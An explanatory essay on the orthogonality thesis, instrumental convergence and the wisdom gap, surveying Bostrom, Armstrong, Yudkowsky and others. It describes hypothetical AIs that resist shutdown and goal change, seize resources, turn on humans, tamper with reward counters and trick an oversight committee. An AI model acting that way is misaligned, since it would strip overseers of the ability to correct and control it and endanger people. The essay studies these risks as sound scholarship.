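# The orthogonality thesis and whether intelligence can outrun moral wisdom

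## What the two claims say

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, and many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous now use it as a premise. Writers on the subject often also make an older claim, that humanity's technical power has grown faster than its moral and political wisdom. This shortfall is called the wisdom gap. The two claims are easy to confuse because both are about great power that could be misused.

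Two cases help to distinguish the claims. The first is an imaginary one from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). A well-meaning team of programmers builds a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds at almost everything. They make a serious mistake in designing its goals, and its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. The machine converts the Earth into paperclip factories, moves on to space, and resists any attempt to change its goal. It pursues this worthless goal with brilliant engineering and strategy.

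The other case actually happened, on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts it in *The Precipice* (2020). An American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. The crew was out of radio contact and did not know whether war had already begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 happened to be carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Kennedy and Khrushchev both worked hard to avoid a nuclear war, but Khrushchev could not fully control his forces in Cuba, and the Americans did not know that more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons were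 there for use against an invasion fleet.

The paperclip machine has all the skill it needs and a bad goal, while the two governments had a goal nearly everyone would endorse but lacked the knowledge and control to be sure of reaching it.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, each point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist. Bostrom added that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...".

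Intelligence has a narrow meaning in that sentence. It is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or roughly how good an agent is at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Someone who plans a burglary well uses the same ability as someone who plans a rescue well. In everyday speech, people who call someone intelligent often mean that the person has good sense too. Even Bostrom, in his 2003 paper, counted "general wisdom" among the things a superintelligence would be good at, which makes the paperclip machine sound stranger than it does under the 2012 definition.

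Bostrom also avoided the word "rationality", because some philosophers give it a broader meaning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning is all that "intelligence" covers. In a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), John Danaher compared Bostrom's usage with that of economists. A philosopher might call a person irrational whose great desire is to count every blade of grass in the world, while an economist would judge only whether the person acts on that desire consistently. Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" is close to the economist's sense of "rationality",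 but it also includes a great deal of practical skill.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it leads to something else. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives an everyday example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness hurts. If you then ask why he minds being hurt, he has no further reason to give. Exercise and health are instrumental goals for this man, and freedom from pain is a final one. Hume saw that the man could also give other reasons for wanting health (it lets him work, work brings money, and money buys pleasure), but thought that the reasons must end somewhere.

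Danaher pointed out that Bostrom's later book on the subject never defines a final goal. In Danaher's reading, everything else an agent does serves its final goals. That description fits the paperclip machine better than it fits people, who have competing drives and ideals and, as Bostrom granted in 2003, may have no single top goal. The plainer definition allows for an agent with several conflicting final goals.

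### How much the thesis claims

The words "possible" and "in principle" limit what the thesis claims. Bostrom explained in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal, even one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, likewise treats it as a claim about the whole space of possible designs, namely that for a given goal, at least one possible agent pursues it intelligently. That space includes kind machines as well as paperclip makers, and the thesis implies nothing about which a researcher would want to build. It is also not a moral claim, so a person can accept it without thinking that paperclips matter as much as people do.

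This is the possibility version of the thesis. People who cite the thesis sometimes mean something stronger. The practical version is that the methods engineers actually use could easily produce highly intelligent agents with bad or strange goals. The statistical version is that you can infer almost nothing about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. An argument for the possibility version does not establish either of these. Bostrom goes slightly beyond the possibility version in the same paper, remarking that a superintelligence devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

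Yudkowsky also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent with the goal in question is possible. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings. The only difficulty in its thinking is working out how to reach the goal. Both forms oppose the common intuition that a truly smart machine would see that its goal was pointless and choose a better one. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, identifies this intuition as the target of the thesis. Defenders of the thesis reply that working out how to reach a goal is a separate task from having it.

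The qualifier "more or less" allows for some exceptions. Bostrom noted that a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent also does not have a goal if the instructions for it sit in memory and never affect a choice. Connecting them to the agent's decisions may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

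Yudkowsky adds a few more exceptions. No mind, however intelligent, could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Some particular designs can pursue only certain kinds of goals, such as those about the signals that reach their own sensors. Some goals also specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. None of these exceptions rules out the original paperclip machine, whose goal is simple, achievable and unrelated to its own intelligence.

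### Instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis alone does not explain why a machine with a pointless goal, such as calculating pi, might be dangerous. The explanation comes from a second claim in the same paper, instrumental convergence, which holds that some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine built to calculate pi would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computers, because both would let it calculate more digits. It would not need a survival instinct or greed. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which people do without any inner drive to do it, because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want. A modest goal does not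 necessarily limit this behavior. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. Human beings could matter to such an agent as possible threats and as physical material it could put to other uses. A pi-calculating machine that was merely indifferent to people might therefore cooperate with them for as long as that produced more digits, and turn on them once it expected to do better without them.

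The strength of this claim depends on what "likely to pursue" means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, made the idea more precise by imagining a rational agent with randomly chosen final goals. A goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated a thing's usefulness from the likelihood that agents will pursue it. Bostrom's definition joins the two with the word "implying". Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. The paperclip machine has no such scruples, because the example gives it only one final goal. It is a much bigger step again to say that agents will seek so much power that humanity permanently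 loses control of its future.

### The wisdom gap

The idea that human power has outrun human wisdom is old, and Ord gives a clear recent statement of it. Technology has made humanity able to destroy itself, Ord argues, yet "humanity's wisdom has grown only falteringly, if at all, and lags dangerously behind". The claim is about relative rates of growth, so the gap could widen even in a society that became a little wiser every decade, if its weapons improved faster. Ord counts the spread of moral concern to women, children, foreigners and minorities as real progress.

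"Wisdom" is a vague word for what is missing, and so is "moral and political maturity", which people often use instead. The longer phrase covers motives, foresight, coordination and institutions, and a society can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

Motives are what people care about, and whom. Barack Obama was talking about motives when, in a speech that Ord quotes, he called for a "moral revolution" to match the scientific one that split the atom. Foresight means seeing consequences early enough to act on them. In a talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure...* (2020), Ord compared humanity to an adolescent who gambles with the rest of life while thinking only about the next few hours. If the whole lifespan of the species were one human life, a four-year election cycle would last about four hours. Such short-sightedness is especially harmful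 when the danger is extinction, because nobody can learn to avoid extinction by trial and error.

Coordination is the ability of people who all want to avoid a disaster to act together to avoid it, across borders and, in Ord's view, across generations. Institutions are the standing rules and bodies that make good conduct depend less on who happens to be present. The submarine case looks more like a failure of these than of motives. Arkhipov had a veto on B-59 because he was the flotilla's commander and happened to be stationed there, and nobody on the other three boats had one.

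Foresight is an awkward item on the list, because prediction and planning are also what Bostrom means by intelligence. A society that got better at them would close part of the gap without any change in people's motives, which correspond to final goals. People disagree about whether wisdom is a skill, a set of aims or some of each, and the answer affects how much of the gap greater intelligence could close.

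People now discuss the gap in relation to AI as well as nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects humanity to receive almost unimaginable power soon and calls it deeply unclear whether society's political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. His claim is more cautious than that of Ord, who asserts that the gap exists.

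Bostrom has made both claims. The Financial Times, in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), quoted a passage from his book in which he compares humans facing superintelligence to small children playing with a bomb and complains of "the immaturity of our conduct". He is describing the immaturity of people, not of the machine. The orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, so it would be true or false even if nobody ever built a thinking machine. The wisdom gap is about an actual civilisation at a particular time, and it could exist without computers, since nuclear weapons are enough to raise the problem. A coherent description of a brilliant machine with a worthless goal gives at least some support to the orthogonality thesis, but finding out whether a society has fallen behind its own technology requires looking at how that society has behaved.

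## The case that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

People who doubt the orthogonality thesis often argue that as a machine grows more intelligent, it learns more truths, including truths about right and wrong. Once it believes that turning people into paperclips is wrong, it stops wanting to do it. Defenders of the thesis have to reject at least one of these steps, and the oldest way of doing so comes from David Hume.

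### Belief and desire

Hume held that reason alone can never move anyone to act. *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists this first among his four best-known claims about ethics, along with his description of reason as the "slave of the passions". By passions he meant wants and feelings. Someone who knows there is water in the kitchen won't go and get it unless they are thirsty or want it for some other purpose.

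Philosophers now call a version of this view the Humean theory of motivation. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* distinguishes beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". If a man's car is not in the garage, he should change his belief that it is there, but if he wants it there, he moves the car.

On this view, reason still has some power over desire. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume allowed that a passion can be unreasonable in two ways. It can rest on a false belief, as when someone mistakes the cat for a burglar and is afraid, or the person can choose means that will not achieve the end. Where neither mistake occurs, reason has nothing to correct. Hume therefore wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. The paperclip machine makes neither mistake, since it has accurate information about paperclips and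 is very good at making them.

If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being motivated by any of them. But his theory has opponents, including besire theorists, who think a belief can sometimes motivate without a separate desire. Bostrom therefore tried not to depend on Hume's theory, and described three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

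The agent might have a stronger competing desire. A machine might feel some pull from its belief that killing is wrong and kill anyway, much as a smoker who sincerely thinks he should stop lights another cigarette. But this reply concedes that the machine has a weak moral motive, so paperclips are no longer all it wants, and it might spare people whenever doing so meant making only slightly fewer paperclips.

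Alternatively, great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs. A machine could predict what people will call wrong without judging anything to be wrong, just as an anthropologist can predict what a religion's members will consider a sin without sharing their religion. Opponents of the thesis dispute whether anyone could predict people very well without sharing their beliefs.

Bostrom also suggests that engineers might build a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. The question of which beliefs motivate action would then not arise. He says this would work if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal. That condition is close to the thesis itself, so the suggestion adds little independent support.

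Another objection is that a machine with a pointless goal would not be fully rational. Bostrom answers that it could still plan perfectly well, like Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. On Monday the man knows that he will mind Tuesday's pain as much as anybody when it comes. If he needs an operation, he can compare surgeons, estimate his recovery time, and book the best surgeon for a Tuesday without anaesthetic, because the anaesthetic would give him a slight headache on Wednesday.

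Bostrom then applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly without whatever faculty full understanding requires.

The comparison works better for some goals than for others. If the man's aim were to minimize the total pain in his life, he would be a terrible planner, because he would keep scheduling agony for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine that lacked a moral faculty would be just as skilled only if it could reach its goal without one. A machine that counts grains of sand obviously could. It is less obvious that a machine that has to outwit people could, since it would need to know a great deal about how they make moral judgments. The defender has to say that the machine only needs to know about those judgments, not share them.

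A critic could also refuse to call any machine intelligent unless its goals were sensible. Yudkowsky replies that a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture the energy of a star, would be just as powerful whatever people called it. He is right, and that is a good reason to study planning skill under some name. But Bostrom's side cannot settle the matter by definition either, because people could agree on the words and still not know whether a mind can have that much planning skill without better goals.

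### One planner with two goals

A small calculation shows what it would mean for skill and goals to be separate. Suppose a planning program runs a wire factory for a month and has three options. It can carry on as now, which will yield 100,000 paperclips and enough surgical wire to treat 60 patients. It can convert the whole factory to surgical wire, which has a 90% chance of working and would then supply 500 patients. Or it can convert the whole factory to a faster paperclip machine, which has an 80% chance of working and would then make 200,000 paperclips. If either change fails, the factory produces nothing that month.

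Those predictions are the program's model of the world. To choose between the actions, the program also needs a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. For each action it multiplies the score of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

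It then takes the action with the highest total. Here are the totals under two utility functions, one that counts paperclips and one that counts patients treated.

| Action | Utility = paperclips | Utility = patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100,000 | 60 |
| Convert to surgical wire | 0 | 0.9 × 500 = 450 |
| Install the faster paperclip machine | 0.8 × 200,000 = 160,000 | 0 |

The program that counts paperclips installs the faster machine, and the program that counts patients converts the factory. Both use the same predictions, arithmetic and search for the highest total, and they differ only in their scoring rule.

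If the program were worse at predicting, it might wrongly assign any change to the machinery only a 10% chance of working. The faster machine would then appear to be worth 20,000 paperclips and the conversion 50 patients, so the program would leave the machinery unchanged under either scoring rule. This error would lower its expected score by 60,000 paperclips under one rule and 390 patients under the other. Accurate prediction is useful for both goals, which is why Bostrom can treat it as a quantity that varies independently of them.

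The example assumes the separation it illustrates, because the programmer wrote the scoring rule as its own piece of code. No one can find a separate rule like that in a human brain. Yudkowsky's argument for the thesis avoids this assumption by starting from what people can already do. He imagines aliens credibly offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would also keep growing food, because starving people can't make paperclips. He reasons that if people could do this planning for pay, a machine could do it because it wanted the paperclips.

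One might object that people acquired their skills through curiosity and play, which a machine interested only in paperclips would lack. It would never study electromagnetism, for example, and so it would fall behind. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who can see that studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips has found a good plan for making paperclips, and a machine that plans at least as well as that person will find it too. This is a good answer for a machine that is already highly intelligent, but it does not explain how a machine with such narrow interests would have become so intelligent.

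### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a strong reason to protect its final goals from change. He calls this reason goal-content integrity. His argument answers the objection that a highly intelligent paperclip machine, even if one is possible, might soon reflect on its goal, find it worthless and adopt a better one.

Suppose a paperclip machine can rewrite its own code and is considering replacing its goal with concern for human welfare. It predicts that if it keeps its present goal, it will make 1,000,000 paperclips next year. If it adopts the moral goal, it will make only the 10,000 that people need and spend the rest of the year preventing 2,000 deaths. The machine has to choose before its goal changes, so it scores both futures by counting paperclips. Keeping the goal scores 1,000,000 and changing it scores 10,000, since the 2,000 lives add nothing.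 If the rewrite had only a half chance of taking effect, trying it would score 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 505,000, which is still much worse than leaving the goal alone.

A more intelligent machine estimates the effects of changing its goals more accurately, and accurate estimates count against the change. A machine with good goals would resist changing them for the same reason. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee that people would die if he took it, and he does not want them to.

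The argument applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent constantly changes its plans as it learns more, and it drops an instrumental goal as soon as that goal stops being useful. Bostrom also describes several situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal.

The most interesting of these involves trust. Suppose a steel supplier can inspect the paperclip machine's code and will deal only with agents that value keeping their promises for its own sake. With the supplier's steel, the machine could make 3,000,000 paperclips, less the 200,000 it would lose by keeping inconvenient promises. That leaves 2,800,000, well above the 1,000,000 it can make alone, so valuing promises would lead to more paperclips. The machine therefore adopts promise-keeping as a second final goal, and afterwards it will keep its promises even when breaking them would produce more paperclips.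 Here intelligence does lead an agent towards a somewhat more moral goal, but only because another party has something the machine needs and can check the machine's goals. A machine that could fake the inspection or take the steel by force would not have this reason to change.

Other agents may also like or dislike an agent's goals, which can give it a reason to change those goals to please or spite them. Some agents have goals about their own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate. A complicated goal also takes up memory, so an agent may do better to delete a part that will almost never affect a decision and use the space for something else.

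People often let their values change without much resistance. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake even though they may not particularly like children. He suggests they may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change that comes with it. He also thinks people tolerate such changes partly because they do not know exactly what their final goals are. The paperclip machine knows its goal exactly, so the calculation is much simpler for it than for a person.

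Goal preservation gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but it does not ensure that the agent will succeed. An agent might damage its goal by accident while rewriting itself, or fail to foresee the effects of a change. Yudkowsky accepts that it would count against the strong form of the thesis if a paperclip machine had special trouble preserving its goal and a kind machine did not. He also reports a possibility, which he attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that only some goals can survive self-examination in a powerful machine and that goals friendly to humans are not among them. The orthogonality thesis would then be partly false, in a way that would be bad for humans.

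### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom argued for the thesis in a few pages. In 2013 the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defended it at much greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong set aside the debate over moral realism, because no experiment can currently resolve it, and asked which agents could exist and which ones people could build. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he made an exception for goals about the agent's own intelligence, and he also excluded goals too unwieldy for any agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

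He begins with idealised agents, which don't have to be possible to build. For any goal that a device can measure, the device can send the agent a reward, a number that rises with progress towards the goal. In theory, the best possible collector of reward is AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats its surroundings as the output of an unknown computer program. It considers every possible program and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. It weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then works out how much reward each remaining program predicts for each course of action, averages these predictions by weight, and takes the course with the highest average.

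This procedure does not depend on what the reward is for. Someone could connect the signal to a paperclip counter or to a hospital's records, and AIXI would pursue a high number with the same skill. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. A computer could run some versions of it in principle, but they would need enormous computing power.

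Agents like AIXI show that unlimited intelligence can serve any reward signal, which is slightly weaker than showing that it can serve any goal about the outside world. Yudkowsky uses AIXI's computable version as an example of a design whose goals can concern only the signals reaching its own sensors. If its designers attached it to a paperclip counter, it would pursue high readings, and tampering with the counter might be easier than making paperclips. Armstrong also offers a different idealised agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that understands the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside it.

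The next step extends the argument to agents that could physically exist. If one of these impossible super-agents had a goal, G, and set out to design a machine to pursue G on realistic hardware, it would find the best possible design, because its intelligence has no limit. The argument works although the designer could never exist, because a machine can be possible even if nobody is clever enough to design it.

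The argument's weak point is that even the best design for G might be a poor one if G were somehow incompatible with efficient thinking. Armstrong responds by listing what anyone who believed this would have to accept. There would be a goal for which even a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources could not build an efficient machine. A human society that spent a million years on the problem would also fail, and neither training nor evolution could produce such a machine. Armstrong also treats a society acting together as a kind of agent, so a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G would have to be unable to. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

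The list is less formidable than it looks because, as Armstrong says, the later items follow from the claim that no efficient machine could have goal G and only illustrate how strong that claim is. In the example of the society, people who made paperclips because someone threatened or paid them would want the paperclips as a means to safety or money. Armstrong can set this aside because he uses a loose test for having a goal. He counts ice cream among an agent's goals if the agent ends up making it wherever it starts from. On a stricter understanding of final goals, the example shows only that people can plan intelligently for G. It doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether an equally intelligent agent could want G for its own sake.

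Armstrong then considers which AIs people could build, assuming they can build human-level AI at all. If the AI were designed like the wire factory program, an engineer could easily replace one utility function with another. He accepts that neural networks and human brains do not work like this. For these he relies instead on the variety of human motives, since engineers who could copy a human brain into a computer could copy a saint's or a serial killer's.

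To go beyond human motives, Armstrong proposes combining programs. A person with a gun to his head will work hard and cleverly at almost anything the gunman demands, and the threat does not make him less intelligent. In Armstrong's machine, a simple program measures progress towards a goal, G, and threatens to erase a clever program that wants to survive, so the machine as a whole pursues G with human-level skill. The clever program might look for a way to disable the simple one, but Armstrong expects that a humanlike mind would soon accept the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, and that the threat would then be unnecessary.

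He regards superhuman machines as the hardest case because some process, such as repeated self-improvement, would have to produce them, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He mainly argues against convergence, the claim that every superintelligence designed by human beings would end up with one of a small set of goals. His argument relies on goal preservation. Designers who want G will try to stop their creation from drifting away from G, so convergence would have to happen even when designers saw it coming and did all they could to prevent it. He also suspects that some of the idea's appeal comes from its wording. It sounds reasonable that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would carry out the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it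 started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong also has an argument about Oracles, which are superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would happen if someone acted in a certain way. If an Oracle were connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the human-level AI could describe its options, ask what each would lead to, and pick the one that does most for G. Together they would make up a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that anyone could build an Oracle. A believer in convergence might answer that the Oracle would have good goals of its own and would refuse to help. Armstrong finds this strange, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions, and this general ability would have to vanish whenever somebody tried to use it for a different purpose.

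Armstrong says his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely for agents that people could actually build, but do not prove it. He admits that they are weaker against a rival claim he calls incompleteness, which holds only that large categories of goals would be out of reach for any superintelligence people could design. That claim, if true, would still be enough to refute the thesis for such machines. He also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does and keeps it working towards a given goal, but he grants that a vastly superhuman machine could trick any such committee. He thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence will not supply good goals, so they must take care to supply them.

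### From possible to likely

Together, these arguments make the possibility version of the thesis hard to deny. No one has found a contradiction in the idea of a brilliant agent with a worthless goal. Anyone who thinks there must be one has to explain why an agent could plan effectively for that goal when paid to, but not when it wanted the goal for its own sake. The practical version needs different evidence, about the goals that engineers' methods tend to produce. The statistical version needs evidence about how intelligence and goals are related in some actual range of agents.

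People can easily mistake an argument for one version of the thesis for support for another. Yudkowsky, for example, argues from the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. This is a reasonable argument that a strange mind could exist, but it would show how likely people are to build one only if they picked a description at random.

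In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), Effective Altruism Forum member Sasha accused AI-safety advocates in the effective altruism movement of making a motte-and-bailey argument. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give money or time to AI safety.) In a motte-and-bailey argument, people make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when someone attacks it, and later return to the bold one. Here the modest claim is that an intelligent machine with bad goals is possible. The bolder claims are that such machines are a substantial risk in practice and that intelligence and goals have almost no connection.

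Sasha blamed the thesis's name for some of the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". He also blamed ambiguous wording in the original papers. Armstrong wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. Sasha took him to mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but thought the words more naturally suggest that an intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal.

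To find out how others understood the thesis, Sasha ran two informal polls. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples were tiny, and some of the first group may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical connection". Sasha estimated that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who knew the thesis held the statistical version, and the data don't justify a much narrower range. People's written comments are better evidence. Sasha quotes Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Miles asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals without a specific reason to think so. He was treating building an AI as something like choosing its goals at random.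 One reader of the post admitted that they had believed until then that the thesis was the main reason researchers worried about AI.

Several defenders replied in the comments. Steven Byrnes wrote that the possibility version is the real thesis, that it does not show by itself that making AI safe is hard, and that Sasha had overstated how often experts argue as if it did. Byrnes accepted that intelligence and goals are unrelated across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. But he thought an AI made by people was much less likely to have a random goal, because programmers do not choose from that space at random. Another commenter said that the thesis helps counter the common intuition that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent by default. Bostrom drew a similarly modest conclusion, writing that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values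 people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and humility.

The historical record contradicts critics who answered that this comfort was never common because no sensible person thinks it logically impossible for an AI to have bad goals. Armstrong cites András Kornai, whose starting point for research on machine morality was a philosophical argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. Yudkowsky once held a similar hope. According to *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, a reply to an AI researcher who had dismissed the thesis, he used to argue that people should press ahead with superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. He later changed his mind, partly through thinking about orthogonality.

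Even so, losing one reason for confidence is not in itself a reason for alarm. One commenter on that reply observed that the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1. Another saw it as grounds for optimism, since if an AI can have any goal, people "just" need to build one that will improve the world. Sasha expected decent goals mainly because almost all software engineers would prefer not to wipe out humanity and will try to build accordingly. The possibility version does not weaken that reason. It is a problem only for people who expected intelligence to produce good goals without the engineers' effort.

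More recent critics tend to grant at the outset that any goal can, in principle, go with any level of intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, accepts that a genius paperclip maker is possible but denies that training, competition and self-modification would plausibly produce one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the thesis in 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book on the danger of superintelligence. They begin with imaginary birdlike aliens who feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. The aliens are not making a factual mistake that greater intelligence would help them discover. Yudkowsky and Soares then describe a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who would not stop making them on realising that they are boring. They argue that for every mind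 that can work out how to make cubes when it has a reason to, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control its actions. Such a machine might understand human morality better than people do and get full marks in an ethics exam, but its actions would still depend on which option produces the most cubes.

They state that this implies nothing about how easy it is to give an AI a particular goal, and that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others. To argue which preferences those are, they rely on a separate argument about gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance. They think the preferences it instils most easily are complicated, strange and unintended.

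Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about the AI that companies are building therefore needs the practical version but not the statistical one. Even if intelligence were a useful clue to an agent's goals in many settings, the warning would still stand if gradient descent produced dangerous goals and further training did not correct them. The titanium cubes example shows that a machine could become extremely intelligent without correcting its goals. The warning also requires that the machines companies train will in fact fail to correct their goals, which depends on how training shapes those goals as the systems become more capable.

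## The case that greater intelligence brings better goals

Moral convergence is the view that sufficiently intelligent agents will come to have morally good goals, either necessarily or very probably. If it is true, a machine whose only initial goal is to make titanium cubes will correct its goals as it grows more capable, so its makers don't have to get them exactly right at the start. Some people hold this view because they think there are moral truths for the machine to discover. Others think that being fully rational includes respecting other agents, or that nobody can understand the world well without also learning some ethics.

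### Moral truths that motivate

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, the wrongness of killing people to make paperclips is a fact, and one might expect a machine that finds out every other kind of fact to find out this one too. The mathematician Olle Häggström discussed the idea in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and again in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He pointed out that realism alone would not make a machine good. The argument needs two further premises:

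1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which moral claims are true.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it (a very strong form of moral internalism).
4. A superintelligence is sufficiently intelligent.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence will act morally.

Häggström calls the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He calls the second premise moral cognitivism, though philosophers normally use that term for the view that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false.

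Realism and internalism both had plenty of supporters in a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) reports the answers of metaethicists, who specialise in what morality is and how anyone could know about it. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of all respondents. Each figure includes both those who accept a view and those who only lean towards it.

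| View | Metaethicists | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Moral externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it, while externalists think that someone can make that judgement without having any motivation to act on it.

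The argument works only if realism and internalism are both true. If metaethicists' views on the two were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably smaller because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists.

Many internalists accept only a conditional version of their view, on which a sincere moral judgement motivates people if they are psychologically normal, or practically rational, or meet some other condition. They can accept that a doctor with severe depression may judge that she ought to visit a patient and feel no motivation to go, because her illness means that she does not meet the condition. A machine might not meet it either. Other internalists say that the motivation is always there but that a stronger desire can defeat it.

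Dung grants his opponents the strong version of internalism anyway, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates, and argues that it does not help them. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on cruelty, give hospitals good advice, and have no inclination to be kind. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Externalists use amoralists as counterexamples to internalism, but a strong internalist can accept that the professor could exist and say that she is not sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or has never fully mastered the word.

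Strong internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not guarantee that a superintelligence would act morally. A superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips without refuting strong internalism. Dung calls this "not comforting", since a strong internalist would simply conclude that the machine had not made a sincere moral judgement.

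His reply shows that the argument uses "know" in two senses. Great intelligence may well guarantee the professor's kind of moral knowledge, which is enough to pass exams and predict what people will condemn but does not motivate. The other kind includes motivation by definition, so a clever machine might not have it.

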